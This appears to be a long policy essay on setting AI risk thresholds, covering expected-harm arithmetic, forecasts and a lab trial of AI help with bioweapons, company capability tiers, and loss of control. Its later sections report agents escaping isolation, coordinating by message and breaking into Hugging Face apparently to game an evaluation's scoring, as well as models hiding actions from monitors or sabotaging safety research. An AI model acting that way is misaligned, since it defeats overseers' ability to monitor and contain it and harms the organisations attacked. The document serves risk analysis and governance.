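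The same arithmetic also gives one answer to the problem of very small probabilities. If *p* is the chance of a harm that nobody can stop and *H* is its cost, waiting is better when

*p* > 5 / (*H* − 25)

The chance must exceed 1 in 35 when the harm is 200, but only 1 in 39,000 when the harm is 200,000. So when the harm is very large and permanent, people can have a good reason to wait without a precise probability, as long as they are confident it is above a fairly low level. Because they still need some lower limit on the probability, the argument does not replace the rules for unknown probability that came up in the collider debate.

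The example assumes that waiting reveals the truth. If it revealed nothing, waiting a year and then going ahead would yield 25 − 20 = 5, less than the 10 from starting at once. The pause of 1974 made sense because scientists could use it to compare evidence and design weaker bacteria. The later freeze is harder to defend, since the rules stayed in place for about 18 months after the Falmouth meeting had removed much of the reason for them.

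The example also depends on nobody else going ahead. A laboratory that refrains from building a mirror cell gains little safety if a rival builds one, so the argument is stronger for an agreement that covers everyone than for restraint by a single laboratory. Waiting to build mirror bacteria appears to sacrifice little, because chemists can already make many mirror molecules without a living organism, and most of the benefits that only a mirror cell could provide are as far off as the cell itself.

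### What has to be known beforehand

Scientists can say a good deal about a mirror bacterium without building one because it is defined by its key property, reversed molecules. These interact differently with enzymes and receptors, and chemists have studied those interactions for decades. The 1974 letter covered a much more varied class of organisms, with properties that Berg and colleagues said nobody could completely predict. Recombinant DNA could include a gene for a toxin or for a harmless frog protein, so scientists could tell almost nothing about how much harm an organism could do from knowing only that it contained recombinant DNA.

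Judging severity in advance also requires knowing what normally limits the harm. For K-12, the limit was the difficulty of surviving in the gut and spreading from there, which the experts on genes underestimated. For mirror bacteria, the limits are mainly immunity, predators and food supply. The 2024 case is strong where biologists understand these limits and can explain why one of them would fail. Where they do not understand a limit, such as competition for food in the wild, their worst case is an upper bound, and the real harm could be far smaller. Judging irreversibility also requires knowing whether any countermeasure could work once the organism had spread.

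This list doesn't include the probability of the harm or the date when someone could cause it, so a severity ranking can cover a capability that is years away. Some AI capabilities meet these conditions better than others. If a future model could help people grow a known pathogen, doctors would already have evidence about the disease and how well treatment works, even if nobody knew how much the model would help. There is no comparable knowledge about what would limit the damage an AI system might do on its own.

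## AI help with biological weapons, as forecast and as tested

Natural outbreaks have shown how many people a contagious disease can kill. It is much harder to establish how likely an AI model is to help someone cause an outbreak. Researchers have studied this question more closely than any other about catastrophic AI misuse, both by asking experts for forecasts and by watching novices attempt laboratory work with and without AI. AI matched virologists on a written test years earlier than experts expected, but it helped novices in the laboratory far less than they expected.

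### What past epidemics reveal

The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, while SARS killed fewer than a thousand in 2003 before health authorities contained it. Past epidemics therefore give a range of severity, but the upper end is well supported. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) cites a UN body's finding that COVID-19 cost the world trillions of dollars in lost output.

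None of these figures depends on AI, so a regulator could estimate the worst case for a known virus in advance. The estimate would have to allow for vaccines, treatments and how quickly doctors would notice the outbreak.

The probability depends on whether someone wants to cause an epidemic, gets useful help from a model, obtains materials, succeeds in the laboratory and releases a pathogen that then spreads. AI could make some of these steps easier. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten people a year would try and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The yearly chance of an epidemic is then about 0.1%. If AI tripled each person's chance of success, the yearly chance would rise to about 0.3%. It would rise by the same amount if AI tripled the number of people who tried without making any of them more skilled, but a laboratory study can measure only the change in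 skill.

### The forecasts of 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records about biological risks from large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year.

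The participants then considered how the risk would change if AI reached certain results by early 2026. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes this test as 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, developed with 57 virologists. Assuming AI matched that team, the median expert raised their estimate of the yearly risk to 1.5%. Expected deaths would then rise from 300 to 1,500 a year if every such epidemic killed only the minimum of 100,000 people, and from 30,000 to 150,000 if each killed 10 million.

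Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model matched them in April 2025, within months of the survey.

Participants who expected slow progress had to imagine AI matching top virologists several years early, and they may have assumed that AI would then be better at everything else too. That assumption, rather than the test result itself, could explain part of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5%, so the current risk isn't necessarily 1.5%.

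A later survey gives this doubt some support. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) asked 77 forecasters and experts about nearly the same event, a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. By then o3 had matched the virologists, yet the median answer was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different, but a true fivefold increase in risk should have had some effect on the answers.

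The forecasts also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the participants put the risk at 0.005% or lower, and another quarter put it at 1% or higher, which is at least 200 times as much. Any ranking by expected harm would depend heavily on which forecasts a regulator believed.

The experts in the 2025 study put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza. They estimated that the risk would fall to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting round their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The epidemic would be just as severe in both cases, so these measures wouldn't change the capability's place in a ranking by severity. Such a ranking is a sensible way to decide which capabilities need safeguards, but it doesn't help in choosing the safeguards.

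### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the laboratory step directly. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model part of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus that does not cause disease.

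The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the newest AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, though everyone had safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all the core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

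The AI group did somewhat better on partial measures. About 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. More people in the AI group than in the other group reached each of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, except one. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. This is weaker evidence than the main result because they chose the analysis afterwards, since so few people had finished.

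Several observations help explain the modest effect. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells is more useful than reading about it.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform the abilities of an average novice, but much weaker evidence about what a real attacker could do. The researchers made success easier than it would be outside the trial by supplying the laboratory and materials and letting participants work on separate tasks instead of one continuous project. However, participants could not study between sessions, and many were inexperienced at getting good answers from AI, so a more practised user might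 have gained more.

A worst-case estimate also depends on the most capable and determined person, not the average one. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* argues that people overestimate the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to learn from written instructions. Its examples include a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemistry to build a bomb. This single case shows that some untrained people can succeed, though not how often they do. The trial supports a similar point, since five people completed the core tasks with only the internet.

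Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. The models they tested included Claude Opus 4, o3 and, for about the last two weeks of the trial, GPT-5. Newer models have since overtaken all of these. As of early December 2026, no comparable trial with 2026 models is known.

### Errors in opposite directions

The participants in the survey by Parry and colleagues had predicted the results of the trial before they were known.

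| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When AI would match the best team of virologists (2025 study) | After 2030 | April 2025 |
| Novices who complete the core tasks with the internet | 12% | 6.6% |
| Novices who complete them with AI and the internet | 27% | 5.2% |
| Yearly chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 | 0.3%, later 0.2% | Not known |

Virologists gave the least accurate forecasts of the trial's results, with medians of 30% and 40%. Generalist forecasters were the most accurate, with medians of 8% and 16%, although the samples were small. The virologists may have known the subject well without knowing how beginners would cope with it, much as the geneticists at Asilomar knew too little about epidemics.

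Experts therefore misjudged both how soon models would answer difficult questions well and how much those answers would help a beginner. A company that set its threshold at the virology test would have tightened its safeguards years earlier than the experts expected, when the practical danger from novices was probably still small. Laboratory evidence was not available until February 2026, about ten months after o3 matched the virologists, so a company that waited for it would have learned about models that were already being replaced.

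Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. They also considered a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. That result raised their median estimate only from 0.3% to 0.7%, which suggests they thought the other steps would still stop most attackers. In forecasts that nobody has tested yet, they expected the AI group's success rate to reach 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

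### Anthropic's line between known and novel weapons

In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make weapons. The trial, which included the same model, is consistent with that decision. With so few successes, it could not have proved the model safe.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. The company calls these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models.

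| | CB-1, known weapons | CB-2, novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | A well-funded team that includes recent PhDs |
| What the model provides | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and using it | A substitute for expertise that perhaps only hundreds of specialists have |
| Possible harm | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
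| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Reached | Not reached, in Anthropic's judgement |

During 2026, Anthropic became less sure that its models were below the CB-2 threshold. In June it judged that Mythos 5, then its most capable model, was still below the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It gave Opus 5 the same ratings in July. In September, Anthropic said it held its judgment of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and limited direct access to that model to vetted users.

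Outsiders have trouble checking these ratings. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that the CB-2 rating depended mostly on tests that people have to run. Such tests may be closer to real work than automated ones, but they are slow and hard for another group to repeat.

Anthropic (2026) also revised the wording of the threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern", and called the change a clarification. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a third-party record of company policies, the old text concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new text requires a model to stand in for world-leading specialists. If the record is accurate, the change mattered two weeks later, because a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers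 sounds closer to the old threshold than to the new one.

### Severity, skill or novelty

The boundary between CB-1 and CB-2 depends mainly on how scarce the expertise is that a model replaces. A model reaches CB-2 when it replaces experts who are very hard to recruit. The boundary also involves novelty, because Anthropic considers that expertise the main barrier to developing new weapons. OpenAI's High and Critical biological tiers also separate known threats from novel ones.

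CB-2 has a minimum severity, but severity does not separate the tiers. As in OpenAI's scheme, two pathogens that could each kill 10 million people can fall in different tiers if one is known and the other is new. Help with the known one might cause more expected deaths, because many more people have a science degree than belong to a well-funded weapons team.

A new pathogen could still deserve the stricter tier, because existing treatments might not work against it. Karnofsky also expects that a deliberately engineered weapon could do significantly more damage than a natural pandemic. This is plausible, but there has been no such outbreak to measure. The severity of known diseases is clear in advance, but that advantage largely disappears at CB-2. Scientists can reason from biology, as they did about mirror bacteria, or use COVID-19 as a comparison, but the comparison would not show how much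 worse a new pathogen would be.

Very few chemical attacks could have consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, which killed millions. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people. CB-2 is therefore mostly a biological threshold in practice, despite its name.

Anthropic also deliberately defines catastrophic risk differently from California law, which sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Anthropic's policy uses the term for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and the company addresses the legal definition in separate documents. A chemical attack that killed 60 people could therefore count as catastrophic under the law but fall far below the severity that CB-2 requires.

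### Deriving a capability threshold from a level of risk

Company thresholds like these describe what a model can do but do not state how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company or regulator first decide what likelihood and severity of harm it would accept, then model how a capability could lead to that harm and find the level of capability at which the risk becomes too high. Developers would then test for the capability.

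*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, assumes in its main scenario that AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. The report estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a year.

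Suppose a regulator would accept an increase of at most 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of an epidemic. If risk rises in proportion to the share of capable undergraduates, the threshold is

10 × (0.1 ÷ 0.5) = 2 percentage points

A developer could not realistically test for an effect that small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 8.6% at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need roughly 2,200 people in each group, compared with about 76 in the trial by Hong and colleagues. That trial could not even rule out the report's main scenario, since multiplying 6.6% by 2.6 gives about 17%, a rise of more than 10 points.

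The calculation also shows how many expected deaths the regulator has accepted. Dividing 10,000 expected deaths by an increase of 0.5 percentage points gives about 2 million deaths per epidemic, so accepting an increase of 0.1 points means accepting 2,000 expected deaths a year. Few regulators would want to announce that figure, but one of the best arguments for the method is that it makes the figure visible.

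Koessler and colleagues add that a stated limit makes it harder for a company to decide after the tests that whatever risk it found is acceptable, and helps the company divide its safety budget sensibly between hazards. The main objection is the quality of the estimates. In the bioterrorism report, past epidemics can support the estimate of 2 million deaths on average, but the increase of 0.5 percentage points is mostly a matter of judgement. If the true increase were a tenth as large, the threshold would be 20 percentage points instead of 2. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them.

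Experts and forecasters who reviewed the bioterrorism report gave similar median estimates, with high uncertainty. Their agreement is only partly reassuring because the field is small. For example, the report's author thanks Karnofsky, the Forecasting Research Institute and three of the laboratory trial's authors in the acknowledgements.

### The Oxford meeting and the expert survey

A meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative concluded that tiers should reflect expected harm, with estimates of both likelihood and severity wherever possible (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025, *Risk Tiers*). The paper illustrates this with a scheme that accepts an 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of serious harm, but rejects a 95% chance of the insignificant harm and a 5% chance of the serious one. A severity-first ranking would put both chances of serious harm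 above both chances of insignificant harm.

Caputo and colleagues suggest basing tiers on scenarios where numerical estimates would be too uncertain, with a complete disaster at the top and partial ones below. They would base tiers on capabilities only where scenarios also fail, while Koessler and colleagues would rely mainly on capabilities for now. Both groups agree that better estimates should carry more weight, so they differ mostly over how soon the estimates will be good enough.

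Caputo and colleagues consider cybersecurity well suited to numerical risk estimates, because small AI-assisted attacks should come before large ones and organisations already report many incidents. The risk from biological weapons is harder to estimate, because small AI-assisted outbreaks don't happen regularly enough to show how often to expect large ones. A forecaster who puts the chance of a large outbreak at 0.3% a year could wait decades without finding out whether that was right.

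In a separate study, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) received answers from 166 of the 379 experts they invited in autumn 2024. Participants generally supported using several kinds of threshold for different purposes, such as deciding when to examine a model more closely or when to stop development. They also generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that companies might underestimate risks to stay below a threshold.

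They disagreed about how many tiers there should be and how to justify where each begins. Schuett and colleagues did not ask directly whether thresholds were a good idea, and acknowledge that their questions may have implied it. The survey also came before the 2025 forecasts and the trial, so participants could not consider how badly experts would predict both.

### Karnofsky's criteria and the hardest usable tests

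Karnofsky proposes choosing dangerous capabilities in advance without waiting for a full calculation of risk. He calls them tripwires, because a model that reaches one would trigger costly safeguards. A capability should meet five criteria:

- There is a plausible threat model for it.
- Reducing the risk to a low level could be difficult, so developers need to prepare early.
- Without those safeguards, the possible damage is very high.
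- The description is specific enough to guide the design of a demanding test.
- AI might acquire the capability relatively soon.

For damage, he looks for a "nontrivial likelihood" of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a "substantial likelihood" of one costing more than $10 billion. He accepts a lower probability when the harm is larger, so his rule is close to an expected-harm threshold, although he leaves the probabilities to judgement. If "nontrivial" meant 1% and "substantial" meant 10%, both standards would come to $1 billion of expected damage.

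Karnofsky accounts for irreversibility by counting only damage that would remain high even after society had seen the capability and reacted to it. Fraud may not count, because banks could improve their defences after the first wave of thefts. An epidemic is more likely to count, since millions of people could fall ill before a defence was ready.

Two of his six tripwires concern chemical and biological weapons. One is the ability to guide a non-expert through producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon, and the other is the ability to raise several moderately funded state programmes to the level of top experts. To avoid speculation, he mostly considers abilities that some people already have and asks what would happen if a model made them available to many others. This is also a sensible way to judge severity early, because people can study what a human expert could do before an AI can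 do it.

Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with what he calls a limit eval, the hardest relevant test that developers could in principle run within a year or so. For basic weapons, he suggests giving novices an AI model and a set of safe laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, then comparing them with a control group. The trial by Hong and colleagues closely resembles this. If a model did well, Karnofsky says developers should assume there is a strong possibility that it has the dangerous capability, because they would have no harder test to rule it out.

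Limit evals are too slow and expensive to run on every model, so he wants developers to use them as a reference point for designing cheaper tests. A cheaper test should be so much easier than the limit eval that a model that fails it would almost certainly fail the limit eval too. Passing the cheaper test proves much less, as the gap between o3's virology score and the laboratory trial's results suggests. The virology test could therefore help rule out danger from a weak model, but a strong score should lead to a harder test before anyone draws conclusions about epidemics.

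For advanced weapons, Karnofsky would ask people with some expertise to attempt, with a model's help, safe tasks that normally require the best specialists. He cites the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American laboratory challenged physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. A similar test could show whether a model replaces rare biological skill, but not how many people a new pathogen would kill, because nobody could safely make one and let it spread.

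## Loss of control as a harm without precedent

Scientists have no past case to compare with a loss of control over an AI system, whereas they can compare a new pathogen with diseases that have already killed people. In a ranking by worst-case harm, loss of control would probably come first, because it could affect everyone alive and nobody could undo it. But specialists disagree about whether it could happen and how it would lead to a catastrophe. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have each looked for a way to set thresholds for it without estimating how many people it could kill.

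### Why it would rank first

An outbreak slows down when most people are immune, and a chlorine cloud disperses, but the damage from an uncontrolled AI system would depend mainly on what the system could do. If it could make a pathogen and disable power grids, losing control of it could be at least as bad as the worse of those two attacks. A ranking by worst-case harm should therefore place loss of control at least as high as the system's most dangerous capability.

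Loss of control is also irreversible by definition. If people regain control, the event counts only as an incident, however serious it was. But the definition does not determine how large the harm would be. A company could permanently lose control of a copy of a chess program without anyone getting hurt. Meta deals with this by counting only systems with "potential for significant real-world impact", but does not specify how significant the impact must be.

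The path to a catastrophe has roughly four steps. A system becomes able to resist correction, it acts against people's wishes, they fail to stop it, and it kills very many of them. Suppose an optimist puts the chances of these steps at 10%, 1%, 1% and 10%, each assuming the earlier ones have happened, while a pessimist puts them at 90%, 50%, 50% and 50%. If the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the optimist's figures imply 8,000 expected deaths and the pessimist's imply 900 million. These figures are invented, but no evidence so far clearly rules out either set, so there is very little basis for a ranking that considers likelihood. Maximin would rank loss of control first in both cases, because it considers only the worst outcome, and the two people agree about that.

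### Meta's failures of control

Meta added loss of control to its framework in April 2026. For cyberattacks, Meta starts from a final harm, such as large-scale casualties, and works back to the capabilities that could cause it. For loss of control, it instead grades two earlier failures: losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment, and losing the ability to monitor the model in operation.

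Meta declines to list the final harms because "many of which may not be reasonably foreseeable". It also found that many paths to catastrophe involve the failure of the same few controls. A company can therefore monitor those controls without knowing how a catastrophe would unfold.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly uses a benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor-year for damage to a reactor's core as a substitute for a limit on deaths. The substitution works because engineers have modelled how often core damage would release radiation and how many people the release would harm. Meta has no such model for the step from failed control to mass harm. It assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow, reasoning that an AI system would not always perform as intended.

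Whether "eventually" is right depends on how the danger changes over time. Suppose a system nobody can correct has a 1% chance each year of failing catastrophically. The chance that it has failed this way is about 10% after ten years and 63% after a hundred, and it keeps rising towards certainty. But if the yearly chance starts at 1% and then halves every year, perhaps because people move essential services away from the system, the total chance never reaches 2%. Meta's assumption therefore holds only if the danger does not fade quickly and at least some failures would be catastrophic. Most failures of most machines are minor.

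Meta is therefore more lenient with loss of control than with its other risks. Its framework requires a causal path to a catastrophic outcome, but for loss of control it counts the failure of a control as that outcome and assumes the rest of the path. This is reasonable for deciding when to add safeguards, but it doesn't support ranking loss of control above an engineered pandemic, because the severity is assumed.

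Grading controls gives Meta something to test. If a model can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours, Meta has to run harder tests, such as whether the model can do the research work of one of its senior engineers. Meta would also treat AI progress as unusually fast if models repeatedly reached the top of new benchmarks in several fields within six months of publication. Its illustrative standards for accepting a model's risk include a score of at least 40% on MASK, an honesty test, and at most 50% on the Agent Misalignment test. Such scores may work as warnings, but nobody can convert them into a probability of catastrophe, so an outsider cannot tell whether a 50% limit is cautious or reckless.

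### Automated research and sabotage

Google DeepMind and Anthropic use thresholds for AI that can do AI research. Suppose a developer releases a new generation of models every 12 months and needs three months to evaluate each one. If AI makes research five times as fast, a new generation arrives every 2.4 months, before the developer has finished evaluating the last one. BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* covers a blog post in which OpenAI similarly warned that people could lose practical control over AI development if AI did more of the work.

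Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a critical capability level as the minimum set of abilities a model needs to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path. It sets such levels for automated AI research because the ability to do this research could "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks". That could make several kinds of harm more likely, including misuse, so Google does not have to decide which harm would come first or how many people it would affect.

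Misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, has a lower threshold. In April 2026 Google introduced tracked capability levels, which cover risks it calls significant rather than severe and which a model may reach earlier. One covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to act unnoticed and its knowledge of its own circumstances. Google DeepMind (2025) had said that its framework addressed risks in proportion to their severity, but a ranking by worst-case harm would hardly put misalignment in the lower class. The tracked level is still defensible as an early warning, because a model that can hide its actions is a problem for its developer well before it could threaten everyone.

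Google's framework is weaker on when safeguards apply. If a model reaches the critical level for AI research, Google requires adequate protection of the model's weights. It requires its other safeguards against severe harm only before external or high-risk internal deployment, not for further development. Meta, by contrast, expects loss of control to be about as likely in internal use as in any other kind, and a danger that arises during development can place a model in its critical tier. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, considers the tracked levels an improvement but criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

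Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, also covers AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the research of large, top-tier teams in fields such as weapons development, energy and AI itself. A separate entry covers models that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive systems. The concern is that sabotage by such a model could irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe.

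This second entry treats a change in probability as the irreversible harm. If sabotage raised the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people from 1% to 2%, it would add 80 million expected deaths, even though no one had died yet and perhaps no one had noticed the sabotage. This is a sensible way to describe damage to safety research or to the controls on a future model, but the increase is nearly impossible to measure because no one knows the starting probability.

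Anthropic's entry also depends partly on people's choices. If two companies ran the same model but only one gave it access to its most sensitive systems, only that company would face the full danger. A capability ranking would put both copies in the same place. Reducing a model's access may therefore be an easier safeguard than making the model less capable.

### OpenAI's limit based on monitoring

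On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system (one that does what people intend) could end up beyond human control if it far exceeded human understanding. The limits could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable.

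Most of the details come from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI essay that Pachocki had published eight days earlier. A lower perplexity means that a model predicts text better. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a level of perplexity that none of them will go below until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Many current monitors read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer. Pachocki gives a successor to these monitors as an example of a sufficient advance.

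Pachocki gives log-perplexity values, the logarithm of perplexity, on OpenAI's main test data. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the values convert as follows.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Equally likely choices for the next piece of text | Ability that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
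| Expected in future | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted that these abilities would appear at these values. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and suspects that developers may not be testing for them. If developers cannot judge severity before a capability exists, an obvious alternative is a limit that does not depend on severity. For example, they could stop at 0.70 without first describing any harm.

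But the same ignorance makes it hard to choose the limit. A developer that stopped at 0.80 might give up useful mathematics without avoiding any danger, and even 0.70 might already be past the dangerous point. Equal steps in perplexity are also not equally important. Pachocki notes that perplexity must have some lowest achievable value, since text is never fully predictable, and that smaller improvements will bring larger leaps in ability as models approach it. Evenly spaced thresholds would therefore be too coarse near that minimum, where the stakes are highest.

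Perplexity also doesn't reflect advances made after pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns to predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on OpenAI's graph, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. A limit set just below GPT-4's value would have allowed nearly all of that progress. OpenAI therefore wants to combine perplexity with other evaluations, which brings back some of the difficulty of deciding what to test.

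Monitorability is a better criterion than perplexity for loss of control, because people cannot correct a system whose behaviour they cannot see. It is not enough by itself, since a monitor could accurately report an attack but do so too late to stop it. Two models could also be equally easy to monitor while only one of them could make a pathogen, so a limit on unmonitored capability has to be combined with tiers for specific harms.

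Much of the proposal is unfinished. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Pachocki did not specify the monitoring milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. The later post by Altman and Brockman also left open enforcement and the role of governments, according to InfoCom. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

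OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already raised the possibility of capping how fast frontier capability could grow each year. Such a cap would give people more time to respond but let capability rise indefinitely. The new proposal would instead stop developers at a fixed point until monitoring caught up. Pachocki doubts that monitoring will catch up without help. He thinks AI could produce an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that alignment and monitoring are unlikely to progress fast enough for developers to use all of them.

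### What the break-in at Hugging Face is evidence of

The closest thing to a real case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

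The harm was small compared with any threshold for catastrophe, with no known deaths or injuries. Most of the damage from such a break-in is reversible because engineers can rebuild systems and replace passwords, but nobody can make copied data secret again. The larger burden fell on OpenAI, which had to pause work and use extra computing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

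OpenAI stopped the agents, so the incident was not a full loss of control, but the timing is worrying. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI has since designed its monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, which would be a large improvement if the system recognises such activity.

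Other failures that year were similar. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April, and that malicious software from one model had run on 15 systems. According to InfoCom, an OpenAI agent gained access to a public chatbot service during a training task in September, after the company had tightened its controls. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month.

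These incidents are good evidence for the early steps on the path to catastrophe, since they show that agents can act outside the limits their developers set, in large numbers and against real companies. BusinessToday's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that the Hugging Face incident made OpenAI realise its safety assumptions were not strong enough. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and, in its words, no longer relies "on sandboxing alone" (running software in isolated environments). The incident happened in a pre-deployment test, which is a reason to doubt rules that postpone safeguards until a model is deployed.

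They are much weaker evidence about the later steps. Suppose that a fraction *q* of such incidents would be impossible to contain. The chance that *n* independent incidents in a row are all contained is then

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

A single contained incident is compatible with any *q* up to 95%, at the 95% confidence level. Ten contained incidents would lower that limit to about 26%, and about 300 would lower it to 1%. These limits assume that future models resemble past ones and that people notice every incident, but an agent that escaped correction completely might not appear in the record.

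The containment does not prove the optimists right, but it would also be wrong to treat the break-in as a small version of extinction. Small earthquakes help scientists predict large ones because both come from the same process and there are thousands of records. Nobody knows whether an agent that breaks into a company to get a test score and a system that permanently escapes human control differ only in degree. The first two steps are easier to imagine than they were in 2025, but the last two are about as uncertain as before.

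### Losing influence slowly

People could also lose control without any attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. If AI takes over those roles, these institutions lose a reason to serve people, even if every AI system does what its owner asks. For example, a government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies has less need to keep its citizens satisfied, as is true of some oil states today.

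Changes in one area could then weaken people's influence in another. Companies that no longer depend on human workers could use their wealth to shape politics, and governments that no longer depend on voters could stop restraining those companies. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose influence over the systems they live in, and regard that outcome as an existential catastrophe.

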